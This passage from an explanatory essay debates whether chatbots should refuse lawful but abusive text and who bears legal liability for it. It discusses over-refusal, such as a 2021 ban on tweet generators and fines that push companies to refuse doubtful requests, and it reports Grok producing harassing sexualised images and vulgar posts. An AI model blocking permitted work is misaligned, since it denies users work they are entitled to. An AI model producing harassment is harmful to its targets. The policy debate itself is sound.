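Developers' contracts generally put responsibility on the operator. Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through other software. OpenAI's *Service terms* make the builder of a custom version of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for output based on their instructions, but only as between the builder and OpenAI. Maria never agreed to those terms, so they cannot prevent her from suing OpenAI. The contracts also don't help her find an operator who remains anonymous, as Shambaugh's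 attacker did.

### Should models refuse lawful abuse?

Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that writes death threats. The dispute is mainly about text that is insulting, hateful or divisive but legal.

Supporters of restriction start with the people who receive the abuse. Lawfare points out that when users had Grok post sexualised images in replies to a woman, every notification was a new instance of harassment. Abusive text in replies would reach its target in the same way. A model also lets the sender produce such messages with almost no effort, while the target still has to read, block and report them. Prosecuting the sender afterwards is slow and often impossible, whereas a refusal prevents the model from writing the message.

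Some supporters also want companies to pay for the harm. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that US courts should hold them accountable for it. Vergnolle contends that xAI chose to leave safeguards out of Grok for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, it is harder for xAI to put all the blame on its users.

Opponents reply that offensive speech includes satire, angry protest and rude jokes about powerful people. The same request may come from a bully or from a novelist writing about one, and only the user knows which. On this view, the person who knows the purpose and chooses to publish the text should answer for it. Techdirt defends Section 230 on similar grounds, as a way of placing liability on the right party. Opponents can add that a company facing a large fine has an incentive to refuse doubtful requests,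 since it faces no penalty for refusing to write a joke.

Broad restrictions can stop harmless work. In early 2021, OpenAI barred customers from building tweet generators, a rule that excluded ordinary marketing as well as harassment.

The best reply from supporters of restriction is that a refusal doesn't silence anyone. The user can still write the insult, and the First Amendment restrains the government, not a private company that declines to help. This is convincing when one company makes its own choice, but less so when a law forces every company to refuse, or when so many people write with the same few models that the models' limits influence what gets written.

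Refusals by commercial chatbots probably deter some abuse by making it harder to produce. Opponents reasonably reply that a determined harasser can run an open-weight model without safeguards, so refusals may mostly affect law-abiding users. But many people who post abuse are not determined. Grok's "vulgar" posts spread in March 2026 because users only had to ask for them, and some of those users would probably have lost interest if it had refused.

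The two sides are often thinking of different targets. Public debate loses something when a model refuses to mock a minister, but almost nothing when it won't write the fiftieth insult to a village treasurer. A rule that gives private individuals more protection than public figures would therefore be easier to defend than one based on how rude the text is. Models would still make mistakes, because a user can conceal who the target is. The rule also wouldn't settle what to do about a calm, lawful argument that an entire ethnic group doesn't belong.
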